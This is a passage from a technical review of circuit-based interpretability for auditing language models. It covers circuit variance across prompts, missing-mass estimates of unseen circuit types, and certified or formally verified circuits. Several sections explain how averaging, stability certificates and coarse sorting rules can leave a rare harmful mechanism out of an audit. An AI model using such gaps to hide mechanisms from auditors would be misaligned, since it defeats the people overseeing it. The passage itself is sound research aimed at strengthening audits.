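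The clusters mark a consistent difference, but most of the variation is between prompts in the same cluster. Two GPT-2 circuits for prompts with the same name order were, on average, 96 to 98 percent as far apart as two circuits picked from the whole set. With the exact wording held fixed, the figure was 85 to 99 percent in GPT-2, 78 to 92 percent in Pythia, and at least 94 percent in Gemma.

In GPT-2, the difference centres on a head that copies the answer to the output. This head is active in both clusters. If the right name is the second of the two, the head locates it through a signal that seems to mean "second item in a pair". If the right name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Anyone who looked only at which heads were active would have missed this. (A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them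 suggestive.)

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a similar dependence on wording with a different method. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts that test whether a verb agrees with its subject, and found a circuit for each prompt. The prompt templates split into two groups, and circuits overlapped heavily within each group but hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in endless ways. When they used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

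### Shared parts with different wiring

Li and Subramani (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They studied five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. They counted each attention head and each whole MLP block as one component. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top-scoring 10 percent of components as that example's circuit. A task's circuit was the set of components found in at least half of its examples' circuits. In the median case, it covered 88.6 percent of an example's circuit.

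That threshold is low enough that coverage could be 100 percent even if a task had two equally common mechanisms that shared no components, because every component would appear in about half of the circuits. But there was also a common core at stricter thresholds. Components that appeared in at least 85 percent of the circuits covered 61 percent of an example's circuit on average, and those that appeared in every circuit covered 39 percent.

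The core had little to do with the particular task. Li and Subramani compared how much accuracy each task lost when they switched off its own circuit with how much it lost when they switched off the other tasks' circuits. They repeated this with single neurons as the units, and with two scoring methods. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) uses gradients to approximate all the scores at once, while relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradients with a rule that passes credit back from layer to layer.

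| Units and scoring method | Share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers (median) | Extra accuracy lost by switching off the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

With EAP-IG, switching off the heads and MLP blocks in another task's circuit did almost as much damage to a task as switching off those in its own. Much of the overlap between circuits comes from MLP blocks that seem to be needed for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Addition was a partial exception across the models. Switching off the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and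 25 percent on the other tasks.

Neurons showed the reverse pattern. Those that recurred mattered much more to their own task than to others, but made up only a small part of each example's circuit. Sparse features, tested only on Gemma-2 2B, behaved much like neurons.

The two studies are compatible because they describe circuits at different levels of detail. When Franco and colleagues also clustered their circuits using only the heads and MLP blocks in each, prompts with different templates looked much more alike. The templates separated better when the clustering included the edges, and best when it included the signals. A model can use the same components on every prompt and still send different information between them. Similarly, a multilingual model reused its components on prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but many of the signals were specific to one language.

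*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes a similar mixture of core and periphery in graphs that trace how a model comes to represent a concept, such as toxicity. Across 100 prompts per concept, the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. But a random feature rarely appears in a graph, so even a feature that appears 21 times as often may be missing from many graphs.

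If an auditor catalogued attention heads and MLP blocks, the list would look nearly complete after a few prompts, but it would be much the same for harmless and harmful answers. The auditor could distinguish the two by cataloguing neurons or features instead, but most of those found on the next prompt will not belong to any recurring set.

### What an averaged circuit conceals

If a task involves several mechanisms, averaging the scores can blend them into one circuit, and the usual check may not reveal it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by mixing addition with an unrelated task, entity binding, where the model has to recall, for example, which object is in box D. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on addition alone had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, where 1 means it matches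 the full model and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. A circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, and those two scores don't show that it contains two mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made variants of each task that changed the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth.

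They warn that averaging may recover only part of a mechanism that few examples use. Suppose an audit samples 300 prompts, 3 of which use a harmful mechanism, and one of the mechanism's edges scores 1 on those prompts and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.01, so an edge that scores only 0.02 on every prompt will rank above it. If the circuit keeps only the edges with the highest averages, it will omit the harmful mechanism even though the sample contained three examples.

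Grouping the prompts before looking for circuits would help. Rai and colleagues propose doing this by clustering the edge scores. Their method largely separated the two variants in all seven cases where neither circuit had transferred. When at least one had transferred, the circuits from their clusters were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

### How far the circuit moves with the sample

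Méloux and colleagues measured the instability using EAP-IG on three simple tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement (bootstrap resampling) and found a circuit from each. The average Jaccard index between these circuits was 0.561. Two 100-edge circuits with that index would share about 72 edges. On average, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44 percent of prompts.

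Newly generated datasets gave a higher index of 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. The second figure seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that different templates produce nearly disjoint circuits. The results probably differ because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, whereas Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can be similar even when the circuits for individual prompts differ.

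Some of the instability comes from the model and some from the method. When Méloux and colleagues calculated edge scores exactly, without the gradient approximation, the standard deviation between prompts was still about half the mean. With a simpler gradient approximation than EAP-IG, it often exceeded the mean. A larger sample makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between prompts.

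Wu and colleagues reduced the part of this variation that comes from the method. EAP-IG changes the input gradually from x′ to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the edge's activity. Their version multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step, which is more accurate if the activity changes unevenly. With their version, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as with EAP-IG, and often more.

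Choices unrelated to the sample can matter even more. On one task, Méloux and colleagues changed how they combined the scores and what they substituted for the missing edges. The two resulting circuits disagreed with the full model on 19 and 20 percent of prompts, but their Jaccard index was 0.086. (They had 28 and 10 edges, so the index could not have exceeded 0.36.) Li and Subramani found an average index of 0.23 between the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP gave for the same task, compared with 0.56 between the circuits that EAP-IG gave for two different tasks.

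An auditor who reports one circuit from one dataset therefore doesn't show how much the circuit varies between samples of prompts. Méloux and colleagues recommend publishing the average overlap between circuits from at least 100 bootstrap samples, and they tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Other researchers have built methods that certify a circuit's stability.

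### Tests of whether a circuit explains the behaviour

A stable circuit could still be a poor explanation. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) proposed three statistical tests of whether a circuit is good. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often on random examples. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's performance is unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test compares the effect of removing each edge with that of removing a randomly added, irrelevant edge.

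Shi and colleagues applied these three tests to six published circuits. Two came from networks that researchers had built to follow a known program, and both passed all three tests. The other four came from trained models, and none of them passed the equivalence test. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the other two tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The GPT-2 circuits for indirect objects and for choosing a later year failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the later-year circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

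Each of those two circuits was still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 percent as many edges as the full model. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant discrepancy, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on what the researcher does with the rest of the model while running the circuit by itself. The researcher might set the rest of the model's activity to zero, for example, or copy it from a run on a corrupted prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), found that small and reasonable changes of this sort often alter the score significantly. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows the procedure that produced it.

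Scores for single prompts can also be wild, and Wu and colleagues traced the extreme ones mostly to arithmetic. They define faithfulness as a ratio,

Φ = Q_circuit / Q_model,

where Q is the change in the output score between the corrupted prompt and the original. Suppose Q_model is 0.8 and Q_circuit is 0.7. Faithfulness is then 0.875, which looks respectable. If Q_model is 0.01 and Q_circuit is 0.11, the gap is the same size but faithfulness is 11. In one real case, the distance of the ratio from 1 was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges and rose to about 80 when they allowed more edges. An auditor who flagged prompts with extreme scores would mostly find prompts on which the model had little preference either way.

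### Estimating what the sample missed

Suppose, in spite of all this, that an auditor has a workable rule for sorting circuits into types. Let π_j be the probability that a prompt drawn from D uses type j. After n random prompts, the missing mass is the total probability of the types that have not appeared:

M_n = Σ_{j unseen} π_j.

The missing mass is the chance that the next prompt uses a type of circuit the auditor has never seen. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, mention fish in a pond and words in a language as typical applications, and note that the standard estimate grew out of Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953. None of the work on missing mass cited here applies it to circuits, so that application is an illustration.

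Type j is absent from all n prompts with probability (1−π_j)^n, so the expected missing mass is

E[M_n] = Σ_j π_j (1−π_j)^n.

Now let K_1 be the number of types that appear exactly once. Type j does so with probability nπ_j(1−π_j)^{n−1}. Adding this up over the types and dividing by n gives

E[K_1]/n = Σ_j π_j (1−π_j)^{n−1} = E[M_{n−1}].

The share of prompts whose type appears only once, called the Good–Turing estimate, is therefore an unbiased estimate of the missing mass after n−1 prompts. On average it slightly overestimates M_n, the missing mass after n prompts, by at most 0.12 percentage points when n is 300.

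To see why it works, suppose we remove one prompt from the sample and check whether its type appears among the others. If we do this for each prompt in turn, the fraction of prompts whose type is new to the rest of the sample is the fraction whose type appears exactly once in the full sample.

If 12 circuit types appear exactly once in 300 prompts, the estimated share of prompts that use an unseen type is 12/300, or 4 percent. At that rate, about 40 million of a billion answers would involve a type of circuit the auditor has never examined. The estimate doesn't depend on how many types appeared more than once. It also can't be used to work out how many types remain unseen, because the 4 percent could be spread across 40 types or 40 million.

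### A bound on the missing mass

With only 300 prompts, the estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. For n = 300, that is a typical error of 4.5 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. No other estimator can do much better in the worst case, because its mean squared error would still be at least 1/(4n), a typical error of 2.9 points.

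A guarantee needs an upper limit that holds with stated confidence. One way to get it is to combine two inequalities, again as an illustration. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a bound, valid for any distribution, under which the missing mass exceeds its expected value by ε or more with probability at most exp(−ε²n). The other inequality has to cover the gap between K_1/n and its own expected value. Changing one prompt changes K_1 by at most 2, and McDiarmid's inequality, a general result about quantities that no single draw can change by much, then limits the chance of a shortfall of t or more to exp(−nt²/2). Giving each inequality half of the error allowance δ yields

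M_n ≤ K_1/n + √(ln(2/δ)/n) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

For 12 singletons in 300 prompts at 95 percent confidence, the three terms are 4, 11.1 and 15.7 percent, which add up to about 31 percent. Bringing the limit within one percentage point of the estimate would take about 215,000 prompts.

Splitting the sample does much better. The auditor builds a catalogue of types from the first 150 prompts, freezes it, and counts how many of the other 150 use a type that isn't in it. Each of these later prompts is an independent trial, and its chance of using a new type is exactly the missing mass of the frozen catalogue, so the Clopper–Pearson formula applies. If 8 of the 150 use a new type, the upper limit on the missing mass is 9.4 percent. The auditor can then add the new types to the catalogue, and the limit still holds because additions can only shrink the missing mass.

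Even if none of the 150 were new, the rule of three would put the limit at 2 percent. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) also reports that no estimator of very small missing masses is consistent for every distribution, so an auditor must assume something about how the rare types are distributed.

The missing mass measures how much of the model's use the auditor's understanding doesn't cover, which is different from the failure probability p. If the auditor knew that every catalogued type was harmless on every prompt that uses it, all failures would have to come from unseen types, and p could be no larger than the missing mass. But the auditor can already show that p is below 1 percent from 300 clean outputs, without any graphs. A harmful mechanism used once in a million prompts would almost certainly be absent from the catalogue, but it would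 add only 0.0001 percentage points to the missing mass.

### When two circuits count as the same type

The calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample from D, but the circuit studies didn't choose theirs that way. Franco and colleagues used equal numbers of each template, which makes sense for comparing templates but doesn't reflect how often users write in each style. They also left out prompts that the model got wrong. An auditor can't do that, because the circuits behind bad outputs matter most. If only a quarter of the graphs are readable, as Lindsey and colleagues found, the auditor can't assign the other prompts to a type, and the estimate covers only prompts with readable graphs.

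The estimate also needs a rule for types that stays the same throughout, and the choice of rule can move the result anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. If the rule for the GPT-2 indirect object circuits is "same order of names", there are two types, both appear within a few prompts, and the estimated missing mass is zero. If two circuits must instead match in every edge and signal, nearly every prompt would be its own type, because a typical circuit has more than 200 such elements, and the estimate would be close to 100 percent.

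Even with clustering, someone has to choose where one kind of circuit ends and another begins. When Rai and colleagues pooled three variants each of two tasks, their procedure for choosing the number of clusters gave seven. On mixtures of variants of a single task, the same procedure gave too many clusters, so they set the number by hand. Clusters also change as data arrives, so a circuit that was alone after 200 prompts may join a larger group after 300. The auditor would have to fix the boundaries using separate prompts before starting the count.

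Sorting mistakes affect singletons more than anything else. Suppose every type is common, but the tracing method produces a garbled graph on 4 percent of prompts, each garbled in its own way. In 300 prompts that gives about 12 singletons and an estimate of 4 percent, even though none of them reflects a new mechanism. A coarse sorting rule makes the estimate too low, because an auditor who files a harmful variant under a familiar harmless type never counts it as new.

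*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the Good–Turing estimate to any objects with a distance between them, so circuits don't have to be sorted into fixed types. Instead of singletons, the estimate counts sample points that are further than a chosen distance r from all the others. For circuits, the distance could be one minus the Jaccard index. If 12 of 300 circuits had no neighbour within r, the auditor would estimate a 4 percent chance that the next circuit is further than r from everything in the catalogue. The auditor has to choose r instead of a rule for sorting circuits into types, and still needs a reason to think that circuits within r of each other are equally safe.

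### Sampling components instead of prompts

An auditor could also read a random sample of the model's features instead of sampling prompts. Suppose a model has a million features, ten of them are harmful, and the auditor reads 10,000. Each harmful feature has a 99 percent chance of being left out, so the chance of missing all ten is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to read about 259,000 features. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. If ten of those were harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would have a 99.7 percent chance of missing them all.

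If none of the 10,000 sampled features looks harmful, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 300 of the million features are harmful. That share of features implies nothing about p, because one harmful feature could be active on every prompt or on one in a billion.

Sampling prompts is far better than sampling features at finding features in regular use. The 300 prompts will very probably reveal a feature that is active on 1 percent of prompts, while a random selection of 10,000 features has only a 1 percent chance of including it. Sampling features works better when a feature responds only to a rare trigger, because random prompts will almost never activate it, but a random selection of features still has the same 1 percent chance of including it. Researchers might still struggle to recognise the feature, because they might have no activating text from which to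 label it.

Harm may also come from a combination of features that are each harmless alone. A model that can help biologists needs features for pathogens and features for writing step-by-step instructions, and some ways of using them together are dangerous. A sample of 1 percent of the features has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including both features in a particular pair, and even then, examining them separately would not show that the model ever connects them. The name-copying head in GPT-2 is a harmless example of the same problem, because its role depends on the signals that reach it. Attribution graphs show which features acted together, but only on the prompts the auditor traced.

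## Circuits that come with a proof or a certificate

A sample of prompts shows only what the model did on those prompts, but a proof can cover inputs that nobody has run. Several research groups have therefore tried to attach proofs or certificates to circuits and to explanations of how a network works. Some of the guarantees cover small changes to the list of example prompts, and others cover small changes to a single input. A few cover every input in D, but only for tiny networks.

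### Certifying a circuit against changes to the data

Méloux and colleagues found that resampling the prompts for a task often changes the circuit found. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) respond by keeping only the components that appear in the circuits from nearly every resampling. They start with a set of examples, X, and any algorithm that finds a circuit from examples. They delete each example with probability d, run the algorithm on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times.

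Let v_u(X) be the probability that the algorithm selects component u when run on such a subsample. With a threshold τ of, say, 0.95, the component counts as in the circuit if v_u(X) > τ and as out of it if v_u(X) < 1 − τ. Otherwise the component is undecided, and the certified circuit omits it.

An edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The theorem states that no combination of r or fewer edits can change an "in" or "out" decision, where

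r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln d⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and d = 0.6, r is 1. Raising d to 0.99 raises r to 59.

The formula follows from a short argument. Suppose X′ differs from X by r edits, and the same random deletions apply to both. With probability d^r, the deletions remove every edited example, and the two subsamples are then identical. So v_u can differ between X and X′ by at most 1 − d^r. A component that starts above τ therefore stays above one half as long as

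τ − (1 − d^r) ≥ 1/2,

which rearranges to the formula for r.

This argument proves slightly less than the theorem states. It shows that v_u stays on the same side of one half, but not that it stays above τ. A component at 0.951 could fall to 0.949 after one edit, and a rerun with τ = 0.95 would then make no decision about it. The certificate therefore guarantees that the majority vote on each component stays the same, but the certified circuit could still change.

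Nobody can compute v_u(X) exactly, so Anani and colleagues use the 1,000 runs to test whether it exceeds τ, with the binomial calculation that underlies a Clopper–Pearson bound. They allow a 0.1 percent chance that at least one decision in the circuit is wrong, and divide that allowance equally among the components. ResNet-101, an image classifier, has 3,840 candidate components, so at τ = 0.95 a component passes only if at least 982 of the 1,000 runs agree. On this network the procedure takes only 2.4 times as long as finding one circuit, because the program computes each image's scores once and reuses them.

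The table compares certified circuits with ordinary ones from the same algorithm, each at the size where it was most accurate.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, certified | Components kept, ordinary | Components kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs (ResNet-101) | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers (ResNet-101) | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
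| Indirect objects (GPT-2 Small) | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| Choosing a later year (GPT-2 Small) | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |
| Harder indirect objects, with distracting clauses (GPT-2 Small) | 85% | 91% | 30% | 30% |

The smaller circuits are easier to read, but the accuracy figures for images are harder to interpret. The full network gets only 7 percent of the deliberately difficult photographs right, while the certified circuits get 94 percent. The circuits can score so much higher because the researchers find a separate circuit for each class and test it only on images of that class. A crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100 percent. Accuracy also differs from faithfulness, because a faithful circuit would reproduce the network's mistakes, which are what an auditor most needs to explain.

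### Why a stable circuit can still be wrong

The certificate concerns how the discovery algorithm responds to its data, so an algorithm that ignored the data and always returned the same components would pass with a perfect vote. Real algorithms have biases that resampling can't reveal. For example, Li and Subramani compared two scoring methods that gave very different circuits for the same task. Both circuits could be stable, and certifying them would not show which one, if either, describes the model.

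Stability also doesn't help detect rare mechanisms. In the earlier example, 3 of 300 prompts use a harmful mechanism whose edge needs an average score above 0.02 to enter the circuit. With d = 0.6, a typical subsample has about 120 prompts, and the edge passes only if all three harmful prompts remain after the deletions, which happens in about 6 percent of runs. The certified circuit therefore omits the mechanism, just as the ordinary circuit did.

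A large radius can even be a bad sign. For the language tasks, Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts each and certified circuits at radii of 8 to 59 edits. Radii of 42 and above need d = 0.99. At that setting, a subsample contains one prompt on average, and about 37 percent of subsamples are empty. An edge can therefore get more than 85 percent of the votes, the lowest threshold they used, only if the algorithm also selects it from an empty subsample.

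Consider two tasks with 100 prompts each, and a mixed dataset of 50 prompts from each task. The mixture is 50 edits away from both originals. If the radius is 50 or more, the majority vote on a certified edge must be the same for the mixture as for the original task. No edge can therefore be certified as "in" for one task and "out" for the other under the same algorithm and settings. Certificates this strong favour components that a model needs for everything, which an auditor looking for a specific harmful mechanism would want to set aside.

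More data eases the first of these problems. With 1,000 images per class, a subsample at d = 0.99 still has about ten images, and the circuits certified against 59 edits were more accurate than the ordinary ones on all five image collections. Because 59 edits affect only a small fraction of 1,000 images, the certificate also no longer covers datasets made up mostly of images of something else.

### Proving that a circuit matches the model over a region

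Circuit discovery usually tests whether a circuit matches the full model on a finite set of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that it matches over a continuous region around those inputs. If f_G(z) is the full network's output on an input z, and f_C(z) is the output of the circuit with the rest of the network held at fixed values, they require

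‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ t

for every z within a set distance of any of the chosen inputs. Here t is the largest difference they will tolerate.

They prove this with a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a specified range makes a network produce a forbidden output. Verifiers normally examine one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the circuit and the full network into one larger network that gives both the same input. The combined network's output is forbidden if the circuit's output differs from the full network's by more than t.

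To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and try to delete its components one by one. They keep a deletion only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit stays within the tolerance. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked the tolerance only on sampled inputs. The table gives averages over 100 circuits per collection. The components are neurons for handwritten digits and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) for the other collections.

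| Images | Sampled search: circuits that hold over the whole region | Components, sampled / proved | Seconds per circuit, sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 / 2,971 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 / 612 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 / 991 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 / 180 |

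All the proved circuits hold over the whole region, because the search rejects any deletion that would break the guarantee. They are only 2 to 26 percent larger than the sampled circuits, but each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, compared with a fraction of a second for a sampled one. The sampled search's low scores show that a match on a finite set of inputs is weak evidence of a match even on inputs very close to them.

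The result still depends on the fixed values the researcher assigns to the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that this choice can change faithfulness scores significantly. Hadad and colleagues address this with a second guarantee, for which they keep the circuit's input fixed and let the rest of the network take any activity that an input in the region could cause. When they found circuits by setting the rest of the network to zero or to its average activity, only 33 to 63 percent passed this test. Circuits that the verifier checked during the search all passed, but they took up to 90 minutes each.

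Even a perfect match between a circuit and a network doesn't identify the mechanism the network uses. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components whose outputs combine by exclusive-or (written ⊕, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ). The network always outputs x₂. One component computes x₂ directly, so it is a complete circuit by itself. Two other components compute x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂, which also combine to give x₂. Both circuits match the network on every input, and neither has a component that can be removed without breaking the match, so proving that one is correct doesn't rule out the other.

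### Using an explanation to shorten a proof of accuracy

Both methods so far certify a circuit. An auditor who wants to bound p needs a statement about the whole model's behaviour on D, which is what compact proofs aim to provide. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a model's accuracy on D is at least some number b. If a wrong answer counts as a failure, this means

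p ≤ 1 − b,

with no error allowance δ, because nothing in the argument depends on a random sample.

Their models read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and they trained 151 of them from different random starting points. D gives equal weight to all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Running a model on every input and counting the correct answers proves its exact accuracy, but the length of this proof grows with the number of inputs, so it is infeasible for a language model.

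Knowing how the model works allows shorter proofs. Gross and colleagues found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies whatever it attends to into the output. The head therefore outputs a weighted average that the largest number dominates. They used the mathematics of such averages to prove that the model answers an input correctly if it answers correctly on certain simpler inputs, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. The proof therefore only has to check the simpler inputs. It is called the "cubic" proof because the count of these inputs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

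Even shorter proofs avoid checking all these combinations, for example by replacing the separate effects of many small numbers with the worst effect any of them could have. The table gives average results for some of the 102 proof strategies the researchers tried.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
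| Shorter than cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Shorter than cubic, with a crude bound on leftover error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less compute than running every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The guarantee gets worse quickly as compute is reduced further. The refinement in the fourth row shows how understanding the model helps. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can look at only two variables at a time. Minimising f and g separately is valid but may use a different y in each, a combination that can't occur. If g depends mostly on y, the proof can add g's average over z to f before minimising, so that f and this average use the same y. Knowing where this will help requires knowing which parts of the model vary with which inputs.

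Random sampling gives a tighter bound here than any of the shorter proofs. If an auditor ran 3,000 random inputs and found two errors, the Clopper–Pearson bound on p would be 0.21 percent at 95 percent confidence, compared with 4.7 percent from the cubic proof. A proof would be most useful for failure probabilities far too small to estimate by sampling. But to prove that p is below one in a billion, the approximations in the proof could loosen the bound by no more than one in a billion in total.

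### Why unexplained noise ruins the bound

The guarantees are loose mainly because of the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out. A valid proof has to assume that these parts take whatever values would hurt accuracy most. In the models that find the largest number, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each with one dominant pattern plus small remainders that look like noise. Dropping the remainder from the final product causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues dropped the remainder from each matrix and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

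A thousand errors of 0.01 add up to 10 if they all have the same sign, but their total is typically about 0.3 if their signs are independent and random. A proof has to allow for 10 unless it can show why the errors partly cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks no short explanation of the cancellation exists. They suggest bounding the typical case instead, a looser standard that heuristic arguments adopt.

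Researchers met the same difficulty in later work on other small networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. They found that its MLP approximates an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles under a curve, with one rectangle per neuron. The approximation is off by 3 to 5 percent, but the upper bound on the error that they could prove from the weights, without running every input, was 48 to 70 percent. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding, since errors from neighbouring rectangles partly cancel and they had no efficient way to calculate by how much.

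Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that take two rearrangements of five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. The proof builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores the best wrong one. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be correct on every input where the margin is larger than that bound.

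The proof based on the researchers' own explanation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running all 14,400 inputs. It guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. The researchers inspected these failures and found that many of the networks departed from the explanation in specific ways. A proof based on an earlier explanation by other researchers guaranteed nothing for any network.

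That is a stricter test than the interventions researchers usually use to check attribution graphs. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions that had seemed to support the earlier explanation on a network where it could not be true, and the results again seemed to support it. A tight bound is therefore strong evidence that an explanation is nearly complete. They caution that a useless bound is weaker evidence against an explanation, because the person who wrote the proof may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions.

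### The distance to a frontier language model

Of these methods, only the dataset certificate can already run on ordinary language models, because it treats the discovery algorithm as a black box. The largest model Anani and colleagues tested it on was GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. The verifier has worked on small image classifiers, with circuits of tens of components, and compact proofs have worked on single-layer networks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) attributes the small scale of both to the difficulty of extending proof and verification techniques to modern transformers.

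In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) got closer to a real language model by starting with a network the size of GPT-2 Small and replacing or removing the operations that are hardest to reason about exactly. For the task of closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, he also replaced a learned attention head with a short program. The resulting circuit has three connections. In about 67 seconds, a solver proved that the circuit picks the correct mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, that each connection is necessary for some of those prompts, and that small disturbances to the final internal state never change the choice.

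The proof applies only to the rebuilt network and to the choice between a single and a double quotation mark. The solver found a counterexample outside the list of 1,280 prompts. Somani also tried a nearly identical task, choosing the right closing bracket. The only circuit that matched exactly on that task kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, so a proof about it would simplify very little.

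In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked with unmodified GPT-2 models but certified something narrower, the token an attention head attends to most. Earlier research had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small as detectors of repeated words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, one head behaved as expected in all 60 and the other in 36. When Zhang and colleagues allowed every number in the tokens' internal representations to change by up to 0.0005, they could certify the first head on all 60 sentences and the second on only one. With changes of up to 0.002, they could certify neither head on any sentence.

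For deeper layers, the method's bounds rely on a sampled estimate of the approximation error, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2, so those certificates are weaker than a full proof. On GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), the method certified 41 percent of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. A search for counterexamples found none in 91 percent of cases, so many of the uncertified ones may well be stable too.

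### What a certified neighbourhood implies about other prompts

Let Z be the region that a certificate covers, and D(Z) the chance that a prompt drawn from D falls inside it. Even if an auditor could prove that the model never fails inside Z, the only conclusion about all of D would be

p ≤ 1 − D(Z).

For images, Z includes pictures with slightly altered pixels, which cameras and attackers produce. Text is different because a user can't type a token that lies between two others. Zhang and colleagues calculate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest replacement token. A neighbourhood of that size contains no other prompt, so certifying 300 neighbourhoods covers only the 300 prompts the auditor started with. If prompts are long and rarely repeat, D(Z) is close to zero and the bound on p is close to 1.

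If the auditor draws the 300 prompts at random from D and obtains a certificate for every one, the zero-failure formula gives 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of prompts from D would also receive one. Only the random draw justifies extending the result from the 300 prompts to the rest of D.

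## Estimating behaviour from the weights with heuristic arguments

Where an explanation of a model is incomplete, a proof has to allow for the worst case, even if the errors would typically cancel. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton built their benchmark for rare outputs, wants to estimate the typical case instead. Its researchers hope to estimate a model's failure probability p from the weights by treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason they are related. This could give estimates of probabilities far too small to measure by sampling prompts, but the estimates could be badly wrong if nobody notices an important relation.

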